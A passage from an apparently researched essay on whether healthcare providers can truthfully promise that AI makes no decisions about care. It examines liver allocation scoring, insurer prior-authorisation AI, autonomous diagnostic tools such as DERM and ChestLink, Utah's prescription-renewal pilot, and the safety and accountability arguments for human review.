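The hospital's best defence is that a clinician considered this patient and decided to put them on the pump, with these settings, and the patient agreed. The same defence is weaker for software that returns referrals. A hospital might say that its consultants made the decision when they approved the threshold, but they had never heard of most of the patients it would affect.

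The hospital could also say that each adjustment is too small to count as a decision about care, but that defence is weaker because the adjustments together make up the patient's treatment.

The pump also suits the UK's explicit consent exception better than referral software does. The patient can refuse it and use injections instead, or change her mind later, and she knows what the software is doing.

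### Who is offered a liver

In the UK, a national formula determines who is offered many of the livers available for transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the system, describes it in *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The formula applies to livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria, after patients in the most urgent groups have had priority. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to a nearby transplant centre, which chooses the recipient.

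The formula gives each waiting patient a Transplant Benefit Score, which is how long the patient is expected to live with this liver minus how long they are expected to live without a transplant. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and the transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond.

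A surgeon makes a real decision when accepting or declining a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* found that one liver could go through as many as 18 named offers, though the median was two. But a centre can accept a liver only for the patient named in the offer, even if the surgeon thinks another patient on the ward needs it more. No clinician decides that the patients lower on the list should go without that liver.

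The formula counts survival only over the first five years. Suppose a woman of 30 would live for three of those years without a transplant, and a man of 65 would live for one. With a transplant, each would live for about four and a half. She would gain about one and a half years and he would gain three and a half, so he scores higher and gets the liver, even though she might have lived for another 30 years with it.

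Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace the dispute over age to this limit in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*. The developers chose five years because data covering a longer period were not readily available. A patient group warned them in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would underestimate the benefit to younger people. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* made the same objection in 2025. According to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than those over 60.

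NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that the system was saving lives. Narayanan and colleagues agree that it has saved more lives than the system it replaced, but they suspect this is partly because a national list replaced regional ones. The benefit is less clear in the ninety-month review, where between 6% and 12% of patients in the years since the scheme began died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before. The later period includes the pandemic, which disrupted transplants.

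The score also predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise similar patients without cancer. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in the first three years, and NHS Blood and Transplant revised the formula in 2022. A reader who replied to the essay defended the earlier results, arguing that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The reader also objected to calling the score "AI" and pointed out that the previous system used a statistical formula too.

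Whether the score counts as AI affects what a promise covers. Narayanan and colleagues call it AI because developers derived it from data and it is too complex for a doctor to work out mentally. If it is only a statistical formula, as the reader argued, a promise about AI does not cover it, but a promise to make no automated decisions does. A transplant hospital could still make both promises truthfully, because another organisation produces the ranking and the hospital's surgeons decide whether to accept each liver.

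Errors in the ranking are hard to detect from a hospital. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an "unexpected and untested change" that altered how many patients the liver scheme named for offers. NHS Blood and Transplant removed it after eight days. During that time, a surgeon who received an offer would probably have had no reason to suspect an error, and a patient who missed out would not have known.

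Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient whose case the Financial Times reported in 2023, did notice a problem. She discovered by accident that the score existed, then used a surgeon's online calculator to see how younger people scored. She found no way to appeal, and her doctors could not override the score. NHS Blood and Transplant's policy refers to "mechanisms" for exceptional cases, but in September 2025 *NLOS*, by PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease, still called for an appeals process to be introduced immediately.

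Draft recommendations from an official review of the scheme had included adopting such a process and no longer using age as an unadjusted factor. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that implementation would follow.

### Decisions about paying for care

A hospital's promise does not bind the patient's insurer. An insurer can say that it decides only what to pay for and leaves care to doctors. Cigna could point out that its patients had already been tested when its doctors rejected the claims. That defence is much weaker if the insurer decides before treatment, because a patient who cannot afford the procedure without coverage will not have it.

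California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using AI, an algorithm or any other software tool to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must make the decision after considering the patient's individual circumstances and their doctor's recommendation.

The law is broader than most hospitals' promises. It covers all software, so an insurer cannot avoid it by saying that its system only matches codes. It also covers delays, which hospitals tend to treat as scheduling. But it lets software approve requests on its own, and it applies only to questions of medical necessity, so software could still reject a claim because the policy excludes the treatment.

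SB 1120 does not govern Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Medicare has been testing AI review through a pilot called WISeR since 1 January 2026. The pilot covers six states and will last until the end of 2031, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

Medicare's WISeR pilot covers 15 treatments, including steroid injections for pain and keyhole knee surgery, according to *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026). A doctor uploads the reasons for the treatment, and a private company's AI assesses whether Medicare should pay. Software can approve a request, but CMS's *WISeR payment methodology* requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every refusal.

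The companies have a financial interest in the result. According to CMS's answers to common questions, published by Warren County in New Jersey, they receive a percentage of the savings from their reviews, and CMS will audit them and penalise inappropriate refusals. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, warns that an earlier Medicare scheme that paid auditors in a similar way led to refusals and a large backlog of appeals.

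Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful back condition, was refused a steroid injection three times. After the third refusal, he learned that AI had assessed the request. "It's not even another person at the other end?" he said to a reporter. If the company followed CMS's rules, a clinician reviewed each refusal. It is unclear from the published account whether that clinician studied his records or simply approved what the software proposed.

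Doctors can resubmit a request, as Magnuson's did, but patients may be in pain while they wait. The Washington State Medical Association told Knowles that some patients had waited four weeks or longer, although CMS had promised decisions within 72 hours. A formal appeal is harder because, according to DLA Piper, the doctor must first perform the treatment and submit a claim, with no assurance that Medicare will pay.

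GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that the notice setting up WISeR "substantially affects the rights and obligations" of providers and patients. GAO was deciding whether the notice counted as a rule that the government had to submit to Congress, but its finding also makes it hard to describe the pilot as purely administrative. Senate Democrats have introduced a resolution to roll back the pilot.

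The AMA adopted a stricter policy in June 2026. It opposes using "autonomous or semiautonomous" AI in place of physician review of coverage decisions, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. "Semiautonomous" might cover a system that drafts refusals for a clinician to approve in bulk. The policy also calls for the reviewer to be a physician, while CMS accepts any appropriately licensed clinician. The AMA policy commits the association to campaign for new rules, but insurers do not have to follow it.

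### What separates these decisions

The table shows whether the organisation running each system would keep the promise at the top of the column, assuming it had made that promise and counted the step as a decision about care. The table omits the promise that a clinician remains responsible, because an organisation could keep it in every row by naming a responsible clinician.

| What the software does | No automated decisions | Never AI alone | Every output reviewed | Human can override |
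|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books a patient a routine appointment | Broken | Broken | Broken | Kept, if staff can change it |
| Gives a mammogram one reader instead of two | Broken | Broken | Kept, if the reader considers the score | Kept, if the reader can ask for a second |
| Raises no alert | Broken if it replaces a check | Broken if it replaces a check | Broken | Kept, but of little use |
| Adjusts an insulin dose | Broken | Broken, if the software is AI | Broken | Kept |
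| Ranks a patient too low for a liver offer | Broken | Depends on whether the score is AI | Broken | Broken |
| Proposes refusing payment, for a clinician to review | Kept, if the review is real | Kept, if the review is real | Kept for refusals | Kept |

People set rules in advance for nearly all these systems. A committee approved the liver formula, clinicians defined the triage rules, and a nurse chose the pump's target. The law may treat a pre-set rule as a human decision, but that is a poor guide to patient safety. A rule that returns every letter without a blood test result is at least easy to understand. The liver formula was also set in advance, but it ran for years before its designers corrected how it handled cancer patients.

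It matters more whether someone can undo a decision's effect. A receptionist can bring an appointment forward, and a pump can reduce the next dose. An insurer can reverse a refusal, but the patient will still have spent weeks in pain while waiting. Surgeons can't take back a liver once they have transplanted it into someone else.

A mistake that could be undone may still become permanent if nobody notices it. If a hospital wrongly gives a woman the all-clear after a mammogram, it could order a second reading at any time and might find the cancer while it is still small. But nobody will order one without a reason to doubt the first reading.

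To catch a mistake in time, a person needs information that did not come from the software and the power to act on it. A patient with an insulin pump usually has both, because she can feel her glucose falling and can stop the pump. A patient booking through Smart Triage knows her symptoms but may not know what they mean. Meredith worked out what was wrong with the liver score but could do nothing about it. A person whom a risk tool never flagged may not know that software assessed her.

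A provider that wants its promise to match what patients expect could count a step as a decision about care whenever software changes what happens to a particular patient and nobody can catch a mistake in time. That would include software cancelling a nurse's check because a patient's risk score is low, even if the hospital records no decision.

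## Tools permitted to act without a clinician

Most hospital software gives a clinician at least a nominal role in each decision. But regulators have permitted a few products to complete a task without one, and a provider that uses such a product has to reconcile it with its promises to patients. Four examples are an American eye test, a European tool that reports chest X-rays, a skin cancer test that the NHS is extending across south-east England, and a prescription service in Utah.

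### Eye screening for people with diabetes

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for retinal damage from diabetes in ordinary doctors' practices. It was the first device that the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices any loss of sight, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations, but many patients miss them.

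A staff member photographs the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes, it recommends seeing an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another test in 12 months. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor to read.

The authorisation covers people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The FDA told doctors not to use the software on pregnant patients, on people with symptoms such as floaters or persistent blurred vision, or on anyone who has had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye.

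Abràmoff and colleagues published the main trial in 2018. They recruited 900 people at ten primary care sites and could analyse results for 819. Specialist graders found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them. The software detected 173 of these cases and missed 25. It also referred 65 of the 621 people below that threshold. About one in 23 of the 581 people it cleared should have seen a specialist.

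Later research has looked at whether patients get tested at all. Wolf and colleagues published a trial in 2024 in which 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21 received either the AI test during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second. The participants were younger than the FDA's authorisation allows, so the trial provides little evidence about accuracy in adults, but it shows how many patients go untested when the test requires another appointment. Of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result, 16 later saw a specialist.

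The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance for the software's results. The AMA has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its misdiagnoses. A doctor who tests an ineligible patient or ignores a referral would still be responsible for that.

### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received its European certificate in 2022. It looks for chest X-rays with no abnormality, reports on those itself, and sends the rest to a radiologist. Oxipit introduces it in stages. The software first analyses a hospital's old X-rays, then drafts reports that radiologists check, and only then issues reports on its own.

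Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, without letting it affect anyone's care. A panel of radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, and the software sent 1,090 of those for review, so its sensitivity (the share of abnormal cases it detected) was 99.1%. The hospitals' original reports had a sensitivity of about 72%, perhaps partly because radiologists often leave out minor or long-standing findings.

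But ChestLink cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or about 8% of all the X-rays in the set. It would also have reported ten abnormal X-rays as normal, so ten of its 130 reports, or one in 13, would have been wrong. A hospital that saw only the 99.1% figure would not expect that error rate. Most of the errors were not dangerous, since the panel classed only one of the ten as critical.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of several studies, found that other AI systems could identify more of the normal chest X-rays, over 40% on average, with a mean sensitivity of up to 97.8%. It also found little research under real working conditions and that only a few countries had overcome the legal and practical barriers to autonomous use.

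If ChestLink misses a tumour, the patient could bring a claim against the hospital, the manufacturer or both, depending on national law. For products sold from 9 December 2026, new EU liability rules expressly cover software, and a patient will not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent.

### Skin cancer checks in the NHS

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions after a family doctor urgently refers a patient for suspected cancer. Trained staff photograph the lesion through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens attached to a phone. If DERM labels the lesion as cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. If it labels the lesion benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with advice to watch for changes.

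DERM has a European certificate in Class III, the highest-risk class of medical device, and the certificate allows its use with or without a clinician's review. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) recommended DERM for NHS use for three years while the company gathers more evidence. NICE's committee had first proposed more research instead, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

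In *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that all 18 trusts in NHS England's South East region would use DERM from autumn 2026, extending it to another 9 million people. Twenty-five English trusts already had it. Northern Ireland has also approved autonomous use, according to Skin Analytics (2026).

#### Who checks a benign result

Those numbers don't show how many trusts let DERM discharge patients without a clinician's review. NHS England advises new sites to consider starting with a "second read", in which a clinician also reviews the case, and says they can move to autonomous use once they are confident in how the service works locally. So a trust that joined this autumn may still have a dermatologist checking every benign result.

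Chelsea and Westminster NHS Foundation Trust, in London, has made this change. During its pilot, one of Skin Analytics' consultant dermatologists reviewed every benign case before discharge, according to a case study by the company. The trust's patient leaflet, *Teledermatology Rapid Access Clinic*, now says that if DERM finds all the lesions benign, the patient will get a letter and no further appointment. A dermatologist reviews the images "in all other cases".

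Elsewhere, patients can't easily tell whether a clinician makes the decision. Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Dermatology Imaging Clinic* (2026) says patients may go back to their family doctor "if your lesion is judged to not be cancer", but doesn't say who judges this. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Supporting faster diagnosis in dermatology through AI* describes the technology as "helping clinicians assess skin images", which sounds like decision support. That description could be accurate for its trusts, but it wouldn't be for the same product at Chelsea and Westminster.

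The second read greatly reduces the number of patients discharged from the pathway. NICE reports that second readers at two trusts overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. In the Chelsea and Westminster pilot, DERM and the reviewing dermatologists together discharged 21% of patients, and the company expected up to 38% to be discharged without the review.

In hindsight, most of the second readers' caution was unnecessary. In an evaluation summarised by NIHR ARC KSS, a health research collaboration in south-east England, they overturned 754 of DERM's proposed discharges (36%), and seven of those patients had cancer. These figures imply that DERM proposed about 2,100 discharges, so the second readers caught roughly one cancer for every 300. They also sent about 750 people without cancer for more assessment. A dermatologist might think the extra assessments worthwhile to catch a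 melanoma but not a slow-growing basal cell cancer.

#### How accurate it is

Skin Analytics says that DERM "rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time", apparently meaning that 99.5% of its benign results are correct. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because only 6% of people on the urgent pathway have skin cancer, so a hospital that discharged everyone without examining them would be right 94% of the time.

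The number of cancers DERM misses is more useful to know. NICE reported that DERM's sensitivity was 97% overall and 95% for melanoma, according to company data from NHS services. Of 1,000 urgent referrals, about 60 would have cancer, and at 97% sensitivity DERM would miss about two of them. If it discharged a third of the 1,000, about two of those 330 or so people would have cancer, which roughly matches the 99.5% figure.

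Based on its modelling, the company estimates that the South East rollout could free about 27,000 appointments a year. If each appointment represents one discharged patient, even a 0.5% error rate would mean that about 135 people a year are wrongly told their lesion is harmless.

Dermatologists also miss cancers. In one study that NICE considered, DERM detected 96.0% of cancers and dermatologists seeing patients face to face detected 93.8%. In another, DERM detected 94.0% and dermatologists looking at photographs detected 97.0%. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, which followed the first three months of DERM at a hospital in North West England, found a sensitivity of 95.3% for DERM and 88.5% for dermatologists. That study judged both against laboratory results, which exist only for lesions that are removed or sampled, so a study of this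 kind can miss cancers in people who went home without having a lesion tested.

The company claims that independent work has "proven" DERM to be at least as good as a dermatologist seeing the patient in person. It cites a 2024 report by the consultancy Edge Health, in which 99.8% of DERM's decisions to rule out melanoma were correct, compared with 98.9% of dermatologists' decisions. But while NICE's committee saw no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, it noted that neither of the two comparative studies above had tested whether DERM was equivalent to them.

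The benefit to waiting times is uncertain. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 NHS trusts that had introduced AI triage, presumably DERM, and found no consistent improvement in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis. Some trusts improved and others got worse.

#### Exclusions, consent and responsibility

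DERM is for adults only. It can't assess lesions on the palms, soles, nails or mucous membranes, or under thick hair, and about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible. It also assesses only the lesion in the photograph. A dermatologist might notice a worse one on the patient's back, although NICE's experts said services were currently too stretched for full-body examinations to be practical.

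NICE and NHS England want a clinician to review results for people with black or brown skin throughout the three years. The published studies included almost no one with black skin. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says the company's platform can automatically send patients with black or brown skin to a clinician, but that trusts may consider the recommendation locally because it is only guidance.

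Skin Analytics states in its *Privacy Policy* that it relies on consent for DERM to make "automated decisions about your access to healthcare without any human clinician involvement". The company appears to be using the explicit consent exception in UK law. Patients who think DERM is wrong can ask for a clinician to review the result within a month.

Whether a trust has obtained the right consent depends on what it asks. Bradford asks patients to agree that DERM may assess their photographs. A patient could agree to that and still assume that a doctor would make the decision, so it is doubtful whether this would be explicit consent to a solely automated decision. The right to a review matters most for patients wrongly given an all-clear, but it also helps them least, because people seldom ask for a second opinion after an all-clear.

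If DERM misses a cancer, the trust still owes the patient a duty of care and would be the obvious organisation to sue. It might then try to recover any damages from Skin Analytics. Chelsea and Westminster says that it and the company are jointly responsible for data protection.

In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) launched DERM Zero, a version certified to assess lesions in pharmacies and doctors' practices from an ordinary smartphone photograph, without a dermatoscope. The NHS results came from images taken through a dermatoscope, so they don't show how well the new version works.

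### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs for long-term conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. The patient confirms that they are in Utah, and the software checks their prescription history and asks clinical questions. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and it passes uncertain cases to a doctor. It cannot start a drug, change a treatment or supply controlled substances. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that the pilot also excludes pain management drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables.

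The permission is unusual because no regulator has certified the software as safe. State and federal law do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, explains that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract.

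Utah's pilot of Doctronic's prescription refill tool is meant to let AI prescribe without doctors, but a licensed practitioner must authorise every request in the first of its three phases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The pilot was still in this phase when the state published five months of results in May 2026, although many headlines in January had said that AI was already prescribing without doctors. "Right now it's still humans in the loop, doctors in the loop," Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, adding that the AI was "still doing all the work".

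Accounts differ on when the doctors will step back from reviewing prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review reported that they would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, while *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* refers to the first 250 patients. If the threshold is 250 patients in total, some classes of drug could be left almost untested.

The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Acting alone, it would have renewed six or seven prescriptions per 100 requests against a doctor's judgment. The state says that the company rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

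Both the agreement rate and the risk ratings come from a small sample that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed. The doctors saw the software's recommendation first, which could have made them more likely to agree with it. Utah's AI office has started an independent review. It also says it has no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it will measure most outcomes in later phases.

Before the launch, Doctronic had compared its system with clinicians in 500 urgent care cases, not renewals, and reported that their treatment plans matched in 99.2%. Those data impressed the state, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). But an urgent care patient has a new complaint, while a renewal depends on whether a drug still suits someone who may have taken it for years. Agreement on actual renewals was lower, at 91%.

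Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News (*Paging Dr. Algorithm*) that patients mention headaches or rashes when they come in for a renewal, and a clinician then works out whether the drug is responsible. The software can ask about side effects, but it can't see a rash that the patient doesn't mention. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. It weighed the advantages of access against the fact that many clinicians renew prescriptions with little information.

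TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Utah's medical board called for the state to suspend the pilot and that responsibility for errors remained unclear. In Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026), clinicians in charge of medical licensing said the pilot had blindsided them. Doctronic's malpractice insurance, which holds its system to the same standard as a doctor, can compensate a patient but can't replace professional discipline. A board can suspend a doctor who prescribes carelessly, but Utah has agreed not to use the equivalent rules against Doctronic if the company honours the contract.

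### How the tools limit mistakes

All four tools have a narrow task and a list of cases they must not handle alone.

| Tool | What it can do alone | Main exclusions | What goes to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Clear or refer a patient | Under-22s, pregnancy, eye symptoms, earlier eye disease or treatment | Suspected disease |
| ChestLink | Report a chest X-ray as normal | Any other kind of scan | Every X-ray that might be abnormal |
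| DERM | Clear a lesion, so that the hospital discharges the patient | Under-18s; lesions on palms, soles, nails or mucous membranes | Suspected cancer or pre-cancer; on NICE's advice, all results for black or brown skin |
| Doctronic | Renew a prescription, once the first phase ends | New prescriptions, controlled drugs, injectables | Uncertain cases, and every request in the first phase |

A tool's exclusions work only if staff apply them. LumineticsCore excludes pregnant patients but can't detect pregnancy, so the practice has to ask. Tools that "act alone" therefore still depend on the receptionists, photographers and nurses who decide which patients to use them on.

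The three diagnostic tools also send many healthy people to a clinician so that they miss fewer sick ones. ChestLink passed 72% of the normal X-rays in the Danish study to radiologists. If a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM labels it as the most serious of them. In the North West England study, fewer than half of the lesions that DERM flagged as cancer were cancer. A more cautious tool is safer for the patients it assesses but saves clinicians less time, so a hospital under pressure may be tempted to ask for a less cautious setting.

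Monitoring after launch varies. Doctronic sends the state monthly reports. NICE requires regular checks on DERM's accuracy and can withdraw its recommendation if Skin Analytics fails to gather the promised evidence. But Skin Analytics says that it alone has this obligation and that individual trusts don't have to take part. A trust that chose not to would be relying on data from other hospitals' patients, which might not reveal a fault caused by its own camera or staff.

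### Normal and abnormal results

When one of these diagnostic tools finds something abnormal, the patient usually sees a clinician next. A false alarm causes worry and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy, but the clinician can correct it, using the biopsy result if there is one. This safeguard works only if the patient attends, and in the 2024 trial, nine of the 25 young people with abnormal eye results did not.

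A normal result can end a patient's assessment. Nobody takes a biopsy of a lesion that DERM has cleared, so the hospital learns of a mistake only if the patient returns with a cancer that has grown. To estimate how often DERM misses a cancer, a hospital has to compare its list of discharged patients with later cancer diagnoses. Counting complaints would miss people who went to another hospital or never connected the cancer with the earlier test.

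The tools also differ in how likely a mistake is to be caught later. A patient whom LumineticsCore clears should have another test in a year, and retinopathy usually develops slowly enough for that test to catch a missed case in time. ChestLink's report goes to the doctor who ordered the X-ray, who still has to treat the patient's symptoms and can order a CT scan. A patient whose lesion DERM classes as benign goes home with advice to watch it. A mistake by DERM is the least likely of the three to be caught, because the family doctor referred the patient after being unable to rule out cancer.

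In Utah, the software can renew a prescription without a clinician, which gives the patient more of a drug that may no longer be safe for them. If it refuses, the patient reaches a doctor. The 90-day limit means that an error will be reviewed again within three months, though possibly by the same software.

### Illinois bans AI therapists

In August 2025, Illinois took the opposite approach to Utah with a law on psychotherapy. Licensed therapists there may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists may still use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. Nevada also passed a law in 2025 that bars mental health professionals from using AI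 to deliver care directly but lets them use it for administration.

The Illinois law resembles a health provider's commitment, except that the provider cannot drop it when a better product comes along. It is also stricter than "never AI alone", because it bans AI from holding therapeutic conversations even if a therapist reads the transcript afterwards. But the law covers only therapy, so a clinic in Chicago can use LumineticsCore without breaking it.

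Therapy lacks most of the features that make the other tools easier to control. A conversation about depression is not as clearly bounded as a photograph of one lesion, and no laboratory test can show a week later that the software was wrong. A patient in crisis may also struggle to notice poor advice. These differences are a reason to regulate therapy more strictly than eye screening, but they don't by themselves show that a complete ban is better than testing and supervision.

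### What a trust using DERM could still promise

The table applies the usual promises to an NHS trust that uses DERM on urgent skin referrals.

| Promise | A dermatologist checks every benign result | Nobody checks benign results |
|---|---|---|
| We make no automated decisions | True, if the check is real | False |
| AI alone never decides your care | True, if the check is real | False |
| A professional always reviews AI output | True | False |
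| Staff can override the software | True | True only if someone can recall a discharged patient |
| A clinician remains responsible | True, if the trust has named one | True, if the trust has named one |

A trust can't attribute the decision to the consultants who approved the discharge pathway, because DERM evaluates each lesion. A patient waiting to hear whether she has cancer would hardly accept that discharge from the urgent pathway is only triage and not a decision about her care. The decision is still automated if she consents to it, though her consent may make it lawful.

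The first three promises cover every patient, so they are false even if DERM is the only such tool in the trust and clears only a few patients a week. A trust could keep them by restoring the second read, but it would lose many of the early discharges that led it to buy the software. It could instead name the skin clinic as an exception.

NHS England has the same problem nationally. It allows autonomous use of DERM in its guidance but promises patients that AI will not make decisions. Chelsea and Westminster is more candid in its leaflet, where it tells patients which software will assess them and when no dermatologist will look at their photographs.

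## The arguments for and against excluding automated decisions

Whether an NHS trust that uses DERM should restore the dermatologist's check depends on what the check achieves. Supporters of the commitment cite safety, accountability, individual judgement, trust and skill. Opponents reply that a blanket exclusion makes patients wait for a review that may do them little good.

### Safety

The safety argument is the most common:

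1. Software makes some mistakes that would harm patients.
2. Clinicians who review its output correct enough of these mistakes, and add few enough of their own, to leave patients safer than the software would alone.
3. So health providers should not let software decide alone.

The strongest objection to excluding automated decisions is that human review may not make patients safer, because a reviewer can overrule software when it is right as well as when it is wrong.

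Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested a general version of this claim in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was more accurate to begin with. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they tested much weaker systems than today's. If the pattern still holds, clinician review becomes less useful as software improves, and could eventually do harm.

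In two trials, doctors who used GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-4 did alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using their normal resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), the same group asked 92 doctors how they would manage a patient's care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about the level it reached alone.

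But whoever wrote those cases had already decided which facts mattered. Bean and colleagues showed how much that helps in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). When language models received complete medical scenarios, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. When members of the public consulted the same models about the same scenarios, the participants named one in fewer than 35%, partly because they left out important details. No doctor took part, so the study can't show that a doctor would have done better, but it does show that a model's score on written cases is a poor estimate of how it would perform alone with a patient.

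Trials in working clinics have mostly compared clinicians who use AI with clinicians who don't. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, but patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they had recovered. Researchers from OpenAI, whose model the software used, took part in the study. The Swedish mammography trial that reported its final results in 2026 also favoured AI with a radiologist over radiologists alone. Both studies are good evidence that software helps clinicians. Neither had a group in which AI worked by itself, so they don't show whether care is safer with a clinician involved than with AI alone, as the safety argument claims.

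The second readers of DERM's benign results caught about one cancer in every 300 proposed discharges, but they also called back many healthy people.

In August 2026 a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA argued that in "cognitive medical functions" AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. It predicted that AI would be ready for such tasks in "maybe many" workflows by 2030, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Its authors include medical ethicists at the University of Pennsylvania, but also the chief executive of an AI health company and the investor Vinod Khosla, both of whom could profit if the prediction is right. Most of the trials that would test its forecast have not taken place.

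The safety argument is strongest where a clinician can get information the software doesn't have, by examining the patient or asking another question. It is much weaker where both use the same image and the software interprets it more accurately.

### Accountability

Even if software made fewer mistakes than doctors, patients might still want a person to answer for them:

1. When care harms a patient, someone must explain what happened and answer for it.
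2. Software can't do that.
3. Only the person who made a decision can properly answer for it.
4. So a person must make every decision about a patient's care.

Professional bodies often take this position. The Medical Council of Ireland, the country's regulator of doctors, said in an October 2025 statement that doctors "ultimately remain responsible for their clinical decisions". According to Mondaq, the Council told doctors that their own reasoning and judgement should be the final authority, and that thorough records are crucial for showing accountability.

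In England, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, advises clinicians always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision. If something goes wrong, a court applies the usual legal tests, asking whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way and whether their view withstands logical scrutiny. No case has yet settled how these tests apply to AI. NHS Resolution expects disputes about whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately and used it in line with her training and its regulatory approval, and whether anyone ignored its known limitations.

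The same guidance weakens the claim that only an individual decision-maker can answer to the patient. NHS Resolution's indemnity schemes cover the full range of NHS clinical services, including pilots that involve treating NHS patients. They apply even if an employee used AI in a way the trust had not approved, although they will not pay to defend a criminal charge of gross negligence. NHS Resolution thinks patients are far more likely to claim against the NHS organisation that treated them than against the developer. The trust can therefore investigate, apologise and pay compensation even if none of its doctors looked at the case.

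A patient harmed by an automated decision could still end up without compensation. Suppose a trust chooses an approved tool with care and runs it properly, and the tool misses the patient's cancer but misses cancers no more often than expected. The trust may not have been negligent, and the tool may not have been defective. A patient could also go uncompensated if a competent dermatologist made an understandable mistake, but software adds the problem of recovering money from the supplier. NHS Resolution warns that product liability law may not cover delayed harm, and that harm from an AI device might not become clear for several years. It tells trusts to make suppliers carry adequate indemnity and to agree in advance how the trust would recover its costs.

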